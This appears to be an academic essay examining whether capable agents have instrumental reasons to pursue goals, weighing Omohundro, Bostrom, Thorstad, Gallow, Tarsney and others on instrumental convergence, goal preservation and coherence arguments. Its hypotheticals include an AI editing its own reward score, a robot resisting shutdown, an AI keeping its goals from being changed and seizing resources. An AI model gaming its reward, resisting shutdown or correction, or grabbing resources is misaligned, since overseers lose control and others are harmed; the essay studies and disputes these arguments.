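# Do capable agents have instrumental reasons to pursue goals? The arguments, and what human attitudes to pleasure tell us about AI

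## Goals, pleasure, reward and reasons: the terms

An agent pursues a goal when it steers towards some outcome and adjusts what it does as circumstances change. People and animals do this, and some computer programs do it to a degree. Several arguments in philosophy and AI research conclude that a sufficiently capable agent will pursue goals whatever else it values, because pursuing goals is useful. If these arguments are sound, they also apply to artificial agents, including ones whose values are nothing like a person's. A separate question is how much we can learn about such agents from humans. People often choose a hard project over an easy pleasure, but it is far from obvious that an AI would do the same.

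Suppose a company puts an AI in charge of a chemistry laboratory for a month and asks it to find a cheaper catalyst for making fertiliser. The AI orders materials, books instruments, reads the results and designs the next experiment. A separate program scores its progress from 0 to 100, and the developers used the same kind of score to train it. In the second week the AI discovers it can edit the file that holds the score. It could write 100 and do nothing for the rest of the month. Would it carry on with the chemistry, and why?

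That depends on what the AI wants. If it wants a catalyst, a false 100 doesn't help it. If it wants the number, the remaining two weeks of chemistry are wasted effort, and it may turn to wireheading (triggering one's own pleasure or reward directly instead of doing the work that normally produces it). It may also have no view and keep following habits it learned in training.

### What it takes to have a goal

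In its behavioural sense, goal-directedness is the degree to which a system steers towards some outcome, changing its actions when circumstances change. The philosopher Leonard Dung sets a low standard for it in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. The system must aim for certain states in many kinds of situation and maintain them when something disturbs them. Following Daniel Dennett, he takes "aims for" to mean only that ascribing the goal helps an observer predict, understand or control the system. Bacteria qualify because they reliably avoid noxious substances, but a pocket calculator does not, because it doesn't persistently seek any state.

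In the stronger sense, a system has a goal only if it contains a representation of the outcome that causes the steering. Cognitive scientists tend to use this sense. *A Neurocomputational Account of Flexible Goal-directed Cognition and Consciousness* (2019), for example, defines a goal as "an internal representation of a desirable future state of the world". Dung's demanding version also requires the system to represent how valuable various outcomes are and, separately, which actions lead to which outcomes. The system then works out the expected value of each action and takes the best. An animal acting from habit, by contrast, has only learned that certain actions work well in certain situations. Psychologists tell the two apart by changing the value of the outcome. They teach a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unpleasant to it, and see whether it keeps pressing.

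A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when someone opens a window and off when the sun comes in, so it only just passes the behavioural test. The stronger test is harder to apply. The setting is a physical state that represents a temperature and causes the heating to switch on, so on a lenient reading it is an internal representation of the outcome. But the thermostat fails Dung's version of the test because it has no record of how the heating affects the room. If an electrician replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would keep turning the cooler on when the room was cold.

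Chess programs steer much better, and Dung points out that an observer can sometimes understand one best by ascribing goals to it, such as capturing the opponent's queen. Whether the program has goals in the stronger sense depends on how it is built. A program that searches ahead scores positions and uses rules to work out which positions its moves lead to. If a programmer changes the scoring so that losing every piece counts as a win, it will play differently on its next move. A program that has learned only which move to make in each position will keep playing the old moves until someone retrains it. The two programs might be hard to tell apart under the ordinary rules.

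Dung thinks the best way to predict how a sufficiently complex language model will complete text is to ascribe to it the goal of predicting text accurately. This seems a weak example of a goal, even in the behavioural sense, since the model does nothing to bring about predictable text and meets no obstacles. The case for ascribing a goal is stronger when the model has to act over many steps. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate mazes written out as text. It chose a best available move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest, and rotating or mirroring the maze made no significant difference.

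The researchers then trained small classifiers to read the maze off the model's internal activations. These recovered about 70% of the cells and placed the goal and the model's position within about two squares on average. An average of 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the decoded maze. This is some evidence that the model was heading for the goal using an inaccurate map. The evidence that the map caused the model's moves is much weaker, because altering the activations changed the moves only when the researchers altered every layer at once. Editing single layers at the positions where the classifiers had read the map had no effect.

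A person with a career is the clearest case of an agent pursuing a goal. A doctor who hopes to run a hospital department can describe the job years in advance. She moves to another city for it, retakes an exam, and leaves a committee when it no longer helps her get the job, though much of her working day is still habit.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their main target is *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by MacDermott and colleagues, which rates a system by how well the hypothesis that it is maximising something predicts its decisions. A mouse gets the minimum score for wanting the cheese if it moves at random, and the maximum if it always takes the uniquely best route. Rajcic and Søgaard object that if the cheese is removed, every route is equally good, and a mouse looking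 for cheese looks the same as one that is wandering. They also ask whether the mouse's goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Looking inside the system does not obviously help, because the researcher still has to decide which goals to look for.

Some of these problems have technical answers. Any behaviour perfectly maximises *something* if an observer can choose the goal to fit it, so *Measuring Goal-Directedness* allows only goals that concern states of the world and leave out the system's own actions. The problem of grain is harder, and it arises in the laboratory. "Find a catalyst", "find a catalyst that the scoring program will recognise" and "get a high score" may all predict the same behaviour for two weeks. An observer can distinguish them by changing the situation until they predict different behaviour, and the editable file is one such change.

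### Final goals, instrumental goals and instrumental reasons

A final goal, or final end, is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps bring about something else. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so an AI's competence at chemistry does not reveal which of its goals are final.

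*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if some other action would become just as good if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. Alice waters her plants but would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still set the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were certain to get the money, so he intends to get the money and the car's destruction is a side-effect.

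Both means and ends pass this test. A robot fetching coffee intends to acquire the beans, since it would skip that step if the beans were going to arrive anyway. To find out whether the beans are a final goal, we can guarantee the coffee and see whether the robot still goes after the beans. Similarly, in the laboratory, we can guarantee the AI the score of 100. If it then stops doing chemistry, it was doing chemistry for the score. If it continues, either it has some aim that the score does not capture or it is acting out of habit.

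Final and instrumental goals are not always easy to separate in real systems. Arghal and colleagues also built mazes in which the model needed a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers conjecture that training had taught the model to associate keys with progress in games. This evidence is too weak to call the key a final goal, but the model was clearly drawn to a familiar means that no longer served a purpose. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions, too, often mix people's final goals with their instrumental ones. A manager who rewards the laboratory AI for each completed experiment, believing that this is how chemists find catalysts, makes the means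 part of the goal.

An instrumental reason is a reason to do or adopt something because it serves what the agent already values. Philosophers say that reasons "transmit" from ends to means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) collects cases where the transmission weakens or fails:

- The means may cost too much. Someone who ought to take a job in Alaska could fly there, but not if the ticket costs more than the job pays.
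- The means may be unlikely to work. Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, and to do so he must first accept the commission. He will very probably never write the review, so he arguably has less reason to accept than a punctual colleague has.
- The means may be superfluous. A doctor is already giving a drug that will relieve the pain. A second drug would cancel the first and then combine with it to relieve the same pain, and there seems to be no reason at all to give it.

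Having a reason to do something is also different from being coherent in doing it. Suppose a woman wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin. She is coherent when she mixes the petrol with tonic, but on a view that bases reasons on her actual circumstances, she has no reason to do it. Some philosophers also hold that reasons for ends come from what is really valuable, whatever the agent desires. The definition above leaves that dispute aside and starts from the agent's own values, which suits arguments meant to cover agents with any values.

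### Pleasure, wanting and the reward signal

The AI's score of 100 is its reward, but it doesn't follow that the AI would enjoy the score or even want it.

A reward signal is the number that a learning algorithm uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. For example, if a program learns noughts and crosses from a table of moves, the algorithm adds a little to the entries for the moves it made when it wins and subtracts a little when it loses. Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI that trains systems in this way), wrote that such feedback "need not involve pleasure or pain". The program need not want the number either. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* goes further and predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake, because reward "chisels cognitive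 grooves" into a system and does not give it a goal. This could turn out false for a model that has already read a great deal about reward. The claim that a program need not want reward is safer, because the trained program will still play to win after the learning algorithm is stopped and there is no reward signal.

Pleasure is a feeling that is good to have. Nobody can directly observe a feeling in a rat or a machine, so researchers often study functional pleasure instead, which are internal states that play the role of pleasure in guiding behaviour, whether or not the animal or machine feels anything. Wanting, in the everyday sense, is a desire with an aim that the person could state. Neuroscientists use "wanting", in quotation marks, for an urge triggered by cues. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* distinguishes both from liking.

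*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the best evidence that liking and "wanting" can occur separately. Researchers destroyed 98 to 99% of the dopamine in certain regions of rats' brains. The rats never again ate, drank or sought any reward of their own accord. But when researchers put a sweet solution into the rats' mouths, the rats showed the normal facial signs of enjoying it, such as licking their lips. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which also depletes dopamine, gave normal ratings to chocolate milkshakes even when they were apathetic about getting them.

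The reverse happens too. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for saline. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. The urge guided their behaviour without pleasure or any desire they could report. Everyday wanting can also occur without pleasure, as when someone gets up at five to revise for an exam.

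Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, calls the dissociation only "apparent". On his theory, a single specification of a reward accounts for both the work an animal does to get it and the emotion the animal feels on receiving it, so the two did not have to evolve separately. This explains well why they normally go together in animals, but it seems less able to explain a rat that enjoys sugar and will not cross a cage to get it.

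### Three claims about why agents pursue goals

"Goals are useful, so capable AIs will have them" can mean at least three things, and writers often slide between them.

One claim is that *an agent that values something has reason to set itself intermediate goals*. An AI that values finding a catalyst has reason to make sure the reactor is free on Thursday, without any change in its values. But an agent can have reason to take a step without having reason to make that step a goal now. A new doctoral student will one day have to submit the final paperwork, but she can sensibly wait until the thesis is finished to form that intention.

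A more ambitious claim is that *an agent has reason to acquire new final ends*. Perhaps the AI would do better chemistry if it came to care about accurate records for their own sake, because it would then stop skimping on them when busy. Its reason for changing comes from its old values, but once it has the new end, it will keep good records even when they don't help with the catalyst.

The remaining claim is that *training and markets favour systems that pursue goals*. Suppose the developers train ten versions of the AI and keep the one that finishes the month's work. If persistent steering gets the work done, they keep the persistent version and customers buy it. Dung notes strong financial and scientific incentives to build increasingly agentic systems.

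The claims about intermediate goals and new final ends concern the agent's own reasons, while the claim about training and markets concerns pressures on it from outside. Anyone who says that goals are useful therefore has to specify whether they are useful to the agent or to the people who select it. The two kinds of claim also need different evidence. We can't find out whether an agent has reason to adopt a new end by counting the products on sale, or work out what developers will build from arguments about rationality. An agent can have excellent reasons to plan and never do so, and training can produce an agent that pursues goals relentlessly even though it never valued anything that this would help it achieve.

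### Why having goals is not yet seeking power

An agent seeks power when it tries to accumulate resources or influence that would help it achieve its goals. Knowing that an agent has a goal doesn't tell us whether it can seek power or has any reason to. Dung's account of agency helps with the question of ability. He scores systems on five dimensions, of which goal-directedness is the most basic.

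| Dimension | What it measures | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking and keeping up certain states; at a high level, choosing by the value of outcomes | Keeps working towards a catalyst when experiments fail |
| Autonomy | Starting its own activity; at a high level, relying on what it has learned | Begins new experiments without a prompt |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's mediation | Runs the instruments itself |
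| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over a long period | Orders material in week one for a test in week four |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and reflecting on its own reasons to endorse or reject them | Asks itself whether the score is worth pursuing |

Dung argues that a system needs at least minimal goal-directedness to count as an agent. The other four can vary independently. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with the eyes, scores high on everything except efficacy. Dung rated language models without added tools low on autonomy and efficacy because they waited for a prompt and produced only text. A model with control of a laboratory would score higher on both.

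Dung treats minimal goal-directedness as necessary for power-seeking, and thinks autonomy, efficacy and planning make dangerous forms of power-seeking more likely. A chess program persistently pursues the enemy king but cannot acquire anything off the board. An AI that only answers a chemist's questions might have the same goal as one that runs the whole laboratory, but it can affect the world only through the chemist. He does not think this makes the AI safe, because people could use it to harm others, and it could deceive the chemist or find ways to become more autonomous over time.

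An agent with a goal does not always have a reason to seek power, because power is a means and may be too hard to get, too unlikely to work, or unnecessary. An AI with a month to find a catalyst, for example, might gain nothing by taking over the company's purchasing department. In other situations an agent would have a real instrumental reason, as when Ward and colleagues' coffee robot resists attempts to switch it off because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. Instrumental convergence concerns how common such situations are. It is the claim that some intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, so that many different agents will pursue them. That claim needs premises about the agent's abilities and surroundings, in addition to the fact that it has a goal.

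## Why an agent that values anything has reason to set itself goals

The laboratory AI wants a cheaper catalyst. To test one on Thursday it needs a working reactor, and to have a reactor on Thursday it has to book one on Monday. By Monday afternoon it has a goal, getting the booking, that nobody gave it. The reasoning behind this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent values some outcomes more than others.
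2. Its actions affect which outcomes come about.
3. It knows, at least roughly, which actions lead to which outcomes.
4. It takes suitable means to the outcomes it values.
5. So it adopts intermediate goals, which it pursues because they lead to what it values.

Nothing in the list is about catalysts, so if the argument works for this AI, it should also work for a burglar, a charity or a machine with values that no human shares.

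### Testing the premises

An agent satisfies the premise about values if it prefers one outcome to another, even if that preference is selfless, pointless or unfelt. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose sole goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. This AI would have as much reason as a tourist to arrange transport to the island.

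Wanting an outcome gives an agent no reason to set itself a goal if the agent can't affect whether it happens. Someone may badly want tomorrow to be sunny, but they can't change the weather. Nor is there reason to pursue an outcome that is certain anyway, which is why Alice would stop watering plants that were bound to grow.

The premise about knowledge can fail in two ways. An agent may overlook a useful step, as an AI would if it didn't know about the booking system. It may also have false beliefs that lead it to pursue useless goals. So the argument gives us more reason to expect that an agent will have intermediate goals than to expect any particular ones. Bostrom thinks these goals become easier to predict as agents become more capable, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its true instrumental reasons.

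Much of the difficulty is with the premise that the agent takes suitable means. People intend to pass exams and then don't study. Philosophers call this incoherent, but on one common reading, called "wide-scope", coherence only forbids intending an end while believing that some means is necessary for it and not intending that means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* gives three ways to restore coherence: intend the means, drop the end, or abandon the belief that the means is necessary. A student who gives up on the exam is coherent again and has acquired no new goal. The argument therefore works only if the agent keeps valuing what it values while it works out how to act.

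Bostrom's hypothetical superintelligence nearly meets this premise by definition, since he uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning. But a system that can work out a plan may never act on it.

The conclusion also assumes that the agent must do something before the final step. An AI that could get its catalyst by pressing one button would need no intermediate goals.

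### From Omohundro's drives to Bostrom's thesis

The idea that very different agents need some of the same things is older than AI research. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin finds it in Kant. On one common interpretation, Kant argued that people with limited powers will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, so they have reason to want a world in which people help each other. John Rawls's "primary goods" are likewise things that a rational and reasonable person would want whatever they think a good life is.

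Stephen Omohundro applied this kind of reasoning to AI in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). He argued that advanced systems would tend to preserve themselves and their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. He called these "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" (quoted by Bostrom). According to *Instrumental succession*, some critics still objected that the word implied desire. Bostrom objects that a drive sounds like an inner tug that willpower may resist. He points out that people don't normally have a drive to fill in their tax returns, though in modern societies most of them have good instrumental reasons to do it.

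Bostrom wrote instead of instrumental values. His instrumental convergence thesis is that several of these values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would make success more likely for agents with many different final goals, in many different situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

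*Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the thesis with three AIs. One wants to calculate digits of pi, one wants to fill the universe with diamond, and one wants its reward button to stay pushed. Factories would help all three, because factories can make computers, diamonds, or walls and robots to guard the button. Staying in existence would usually help them too. But a robot that preserves itself only to deliver coffee has no attachment to its own survival, and it might destroy itself more readily than a human would if that were the best way to get the coffee delivered. In a well-functioning mind, instrumental goals last only as long as they are useful. Real systems can keep pursuing them after that, like the language model that kept collecting keys after the researchers had removed the door.

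The means-end argument implies that the AI computing pi and the AI making diamonds will each have some intermediate goals. Convergence is the stronger claim that many of these goals will be the same, and most of the objections are to this claim.

### Useful is not the same as worth pursuing

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's statement into two claims. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom connects the two with the word "implying", but Thorstad denies that the first implies the second.

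An agent might not pursue something even if having it would help. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, observes that being a billionaire might well help him achieve his ends. He is still unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail.

Thorstad's own reason is that agents usually have several values. Suppose the laboratory AI thinks it has a 50% chance of finding a catalyst this month. Another team is using the best reactor, and taking it from them would raise the chance to 60% but ruin their experiment. If the AI values a catalyst at 100 and nothing else, taking the reactor is worth 10 to it, so it takes the reactor. If it also values the other team's experiment at 15, it leaves the reactor alone, even though taking it would still improve its chance of finding a catalyst.

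If the AI's real final goal is the overall ranking that its values add up to, as someone might reply, then taking the reactor makes things worse by the AI's own standards, and Goal Realization is the claim that fails. Either way, the fact that an action would help with most goals doesn't show that most agents will take it.

Gallow considers a different reply, that acquiring resources and technology would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence than for us, so it would pursue them where we don't. He answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is assuming something about its desires. This seems only partly right. An agent that can build a reactor in an hour instead of a month has the rest of the month for other things, which is an advantage given many different desires. But greater ability doesn't help when the agent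 can't avoid damaging something it cares about, such as the other team's experiment.

The AI can still have intermediate goals. If it cares about both projects, it might try to find out when the other team will finish, or look for a reactor elsewhere. Having several values changes which steps are worth taking, and probably gives the agent more to plan.

### What randomly chosen desires predict

Gallow asks how likely an agent is to pursue some means if we know nothing about what it wants, and he treats its desires as a random draw. He gives each way the world could turn out a random number for how well it would satisfy the agent, without favouring any outcome. He then works out how likely each option in particular decisions is to be the rational one.

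In a one-off choice between two options, neither is more likely than the other to have the higher expected value. Each option's expected value is a weighted average of random numbers. If those numbers are independent and equally likely to fall a given distance above or below a shared mean, the difference between the two averages is as likely to be positive as negative.

Gallow finds that, in more complicated choices, an agent with random desires is biased towards options that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources as such.

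To see why chance matters, suppose one option leads to one outcome for sure, while two others are each a coin toss between two further outcomes. The expected value of a coin toss is the average of two values, so it is less likely to be extreme than a single value, and the best of several options tends to have an extreme value. This gives the certain option a small advantage. If the values follow a normal distribution, it is the best option about 37% of the time, compared with 33% if all three options were alike.

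The preference for later choices can be larger. Suppose the AI can start testing a nickel catalyst now, or reserve the reactor and decide tomorrow between iron and cobalt. Each test leads to one outcome, and we draw the values of the three outcomes independently from a single continuous distribution, so the six possible rankings are equally likely. Nickel ranks first in two of them, and iron or cobalt in the other four. So if the AI will choose tomorrow by the values it has today, reserving the reactor leads to the best outcome with probability 2/3.

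The advantage comes from being able to choose, and it is sensitive to costs. Here is how the odds change under some variations, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| What happens if the AI reserves the reactor | Chance that reserving is better than starting the nickel test |
|---|---|
| The AI picks between two outcomes | 67% |
| A coin toss picks between the two outcomes | 50% |
| The AI picks among nine outcomes | 90% |
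| The AI picks between two outcomes, and waiting costs 0.1 | 57% |
| The AI picks between two outcomes, and waiting costs 0.2 | 47% |

Even in the original case, one agent in three does better by starting the nickel test at once, and it makes no mistake in doing so. Gallow also warns that favouring later choices is different from favouring survival or power, although the two can coincide in particular decisions. For example, an AI that spends its whole budget on a second reactor gains a resource but can no longer buy anything else with that money.

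Drawing an agent's desires at random represents complete ignorance about what it wants, but developers know more than that. Gallow accepts the random draws for the sake of argument, but says it is fair to think that training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task than to have any of the many other possible desires. I expect the laboratory AI's job description to predict what it will do on Monday much better than the mathematics of random desires would.

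Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to convergence. He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes, and he assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. He draws its utility function (the numbers it assigns to the outcomes) at random, without favouring any outcome or ruling out any assignment of numbers. A means counts as convergent if pursuing it is rational under most of these utility functions. He shows that power is convergent on several definitions of power, and concludes that the popular claim contains an element of truth.

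But Tarsney also proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options an agent might face. Suppose the AI must choose between an old reactor that is certain to work and can make either of two catalysts, and a new one that can make any of five but may break down. Which is better depends on which catalysts the AI wants and how much more it values its favourite than the alternatives. Without that information, we may not be able to use convergence to predict which reactor it will choose.

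Tarsney thinks convergence is more predictive for agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The intuition is that an agent able to bring about almost any outcome can bring about the one it likes best, so such power is attractive on nearly any set of values, but an AI with one month and one laboratory does not have that option. Tarsney's results also assume that agents maximise expected utility, and he is sceptical of the argument that agents who don't will suffer sure losses, so optimisation will weed them out.

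### What it takes to promote a goal

Sharadin's objection concerns what it means for an act to serve a goal in the first place. Someone who wants to stay dry has an instrumental reason to put up an umbrella, but not if the umbrella is full of holes, because then putting it up does not promote the goal. Almost every philosopher accepts a link of this kind between promotion and instrumental reasons. Sharadin uses it to reconstruct Bostrom's argument for the dangerous case:

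- An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
- Acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal that a superintelligence might have.
- So almost any superintelligence has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources.

Sharadin accepts that the argument is valid and grants the link between reasons and promotion. He thinks the claim about resources depends on what "promotes" means. On probabilistic accounts, roughly, an act promotes a goal by making its achievement more likely. On fit-based accounts, an act promotes a goal by fitting it in the right way. He argues that accepting either kind of account undermines the claim about resources.

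Under the probabilistic idea, whether an action promotes a goal depends on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose the laboratory AI has a 5% chance of finding a catalyst if it does nothing, a 40% chance if it carries on with its present reactor, and a 30% chance if it first spends two weeks acquiring a bigger one. Acquiring the bigger reactor promotes the goal compared with doing nothing but sets it back compared with carrying on. A defender of convergence who says that resources raise the probability of success therefore has to specify the alternative and show that the comparison gives the same result for most goals.

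One reply is to ask, as Gallow and Tarsney do, which of the agent's options has the highest expected value, instead of talking about promotion. This removes the puzzle about the baseline. But we then need to know what the agent's other options are, and convergence was appealing partly because it seemed to require so little information.

Ordinary intermediate goals are much less vulnerable to this objection. If the AI can't test a catalyst without a reactor, and can't get a reactor without booking one, then booking one is better than any alternative that leaves the catalyst untested. Sharadin argues against the claim that almost every goal gives an agent reason to acquire *extreme* amounts of resources. Even if that claim were true, the agent would only have *a* reason, which other reasons could outweigh.

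### Could the agent simply drop the goal?

Bostrom argues that a capable agent would usually keep its final goals fixed. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent them from changing. He calls this goal-content integrity and considers it more fundamental than survival for software that can copy itself, since a particular copy may not matter as long as something with the same goals continues to exist.

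Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the claim that rational agents will, for this reason, tend to preserve their goals. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons). Convergence arguments appeal only to means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

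In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She knows this but doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and doesn't paint on the second, when she no longer has it. She therefore doesn't seem to be failing to pursue a goal she has on either day.

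The natural reply is that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows that it won't be unless she keeps wanting it. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of means you will need later, but they make an exception when the means is continuing to have the goal. By the time Marian leaves the wall unfinished, she no longer has the goal of making it blue, so she never fails to achieve a goal she still has.

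A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* answers that an agent is means-irrational when it doesn't take the necessary means to its goal, even if the goal hasn't failed yet. I find this convincing. A student who wants to pass Friday's exam and tears up her only admission ticket on Monday is irrational on Monday. She is still irrational if she knows that she will have stopped caring about the exam by Friday.

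Another commenter compares two actions that each produce ten paperclips now, one of which also changes the AI's goal from paperclips to cakes. An AI that counts only the next ten paperclips is indifferent between the actions, but an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible over its lifetime has a reason to avoid the change, because it would then make cakes instead. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* argues more generally that an agent fixated on maximising its utility function will never choose an action it expects to alter that function.

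"Never" is too strong, since Bostrom himself lists exceptions. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it, or delete a part of its values that takes more resources to store than it is ever likely to justify. The argument also assumes that the agent judges the future by its present values. An agent that instead judged each future moment by the values it would have at that moment might prefer to switch to values that are very easy to satisfy.

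Southan grants in the discussion that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is usually instrumentally rational. He denies only that dropping the goal is *irrational*. So an agent usually has a means-end reason to keep a goal it could drop, at least if the goal is about how the future turns out. Whether ignoring that reason would be irrational depends on what having a goal involves, and several commenters doubted that something an agent would discard so casually was ever really its goal.

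The means-end argument holds even if Southan and colleagues are right. As long as the AI wants a catalyst, it has reason to book the reactor, though rationality would not require it to keep wanting one.

### Where the values come from

Every version of the argument starts from an agent that already prefers some outcomes to others. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) connects this to Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which concerns what is necessary if some end is to be achieved. A saw must be hard if it is to cut wood, but its hardness doesn't explain why anyone wants wood cut. In Fourie's account, an AI system's ends come from outside it, through design, training and deployment.

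Some philosophers deny that having a goal is enough to create a reason, but this dispute matters less for prediction than for ethics. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz discusses the idea that a murderer can't give himself a reason to poison his victim just by adopting the goal of killing him. A competent murderer who wants his victim dead will look for poison whether or not he has such a reason.

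Gallow raises the more basic question of why an intelligent system couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of these things, or anything else, but he then sets it aside. The means-end argument can't answer this question, because it doesn't explain how an agent comes to want something. Sharadin imagines a magic button that immediately achieves one of the goals of whoever presses it. Any agent with a goal has an instrumental reason to press the button, but an agent indifferent between all outcomes has none, however intelligent it is.

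## Whether inconsistent agents are pushed towards having goals

The means-end argument applies only to agents that already prefer some outcomes to others. Coherence arguments start from agents whose preferences are inconsistent. According to these arguments, an agent whose choices don't fit a consistent ranking of outcomes will suffer losses it could have avoided, so a capable agent should end up with a consistent ranking and pursue whatever it ranks highest.

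Suppose the laboratory AI is choosing among three spectrometers. A is the most accurate and the slowest, C is the least accurate and the fastest, and B is in between. Of any two, the AI prefers the more accurate unless the other is much faster. It prefers A to B and B to C, but it prefers C to A because C is much faster. It will pay 1 unit of its budget to swap an instrument for one it prefers, and a supplier notices this.

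| The supplier offers | Why the AI accepts | Instrument it now holds | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | A | 10 |
| C for A | C is much faster | C | 9 |
| B for C | B is more accurate | B | 8 |
| A for B | A is more accurate | A | 7 |

After three swaps the AI has the instrument it started with and is 3 units poorer, and the supplier can repeat this cycle, which philosophers call a money pump.

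An AI that knows about all three offers in advance can escape. It can predict that it would accept the last one, so taking B would really mean ending up with A and 7 units. It would rather have C and 9 units, so it stops after the first swap. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a trap that catches such an AI too. The supplier makes up to three offers, and moves on to the next only if the AI refuses:

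1. Pay 1 unit, keep A, and end the dealings.
2. Swap A for B, free of charge.
3. Swap A for C, free of charge.

The AI reasons backwards. It would accept C if it got that far, so refusing B means getting C. It prefers B to C, so it would accept B. Refusing to pay at the start therefore means getting B, and the AI would rather pay 1 unit and keep A than get B, so it pays. It could have kept A for free by refusing everything, but it correctly predicts that it wouldn't do so.

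### What the theorems prove

Writers often back up coherence arguments with theorems about expected utility. To find an option's expected utility, we multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

$$EU(X) = \sum_o p_X(o)\,u(o)$$

The best-known theorem, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, is that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

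- *Completeness.* Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence.* If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a lottery between A and some third option to a lottery with the same odds between B and that third option.
- *Continuity.* If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers B to a gamble between A and C when the chance of C is high enough, and prefers the gamble when the chance of A is high enough.

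Independence is easy to violate. Gustafsson describes someone who prefers a sure $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an added one-in-three chance that the person gets nothing whichever option they pick.

This theorem does not concern losses. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) reviewed the results that AI safety writers cite and found none proving that agents who can't be represented as maximising expected utility are liable to choose dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. "Dutch book" arguments do establish sure losses, but only for agents whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability. The Complete Class Theorem does concern dominated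 strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

The link between inconsistency and losses therefore has to come from money pumps, which rest on assumptions about what the agent knows and how it plans. Gustafsson thinks there are compelling money-pump arguments for every axiom except continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid even a one-in-a-billion chance of some terrible outcome. That may be a poor bargain, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the agent gets some protection for its money.

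### The robot that only twitches

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objects that even if a capable AI will maximise expected utility, we cannot infer from this whether it will pursue goals in the ordinary sense. Imagine a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. We can write down a utility function over whole histories of the world that assigns 1 to the history in which the robot makes exactly the twitches it does make, and 0 to every other history. The robot maximises this function perfectly. We can do the same for a rock, or for the AI with the spectrometers. If that AI gives its highest utility to the history in which it goes round in a circle and gives up 3 units, it loses nothing it values by doing so.

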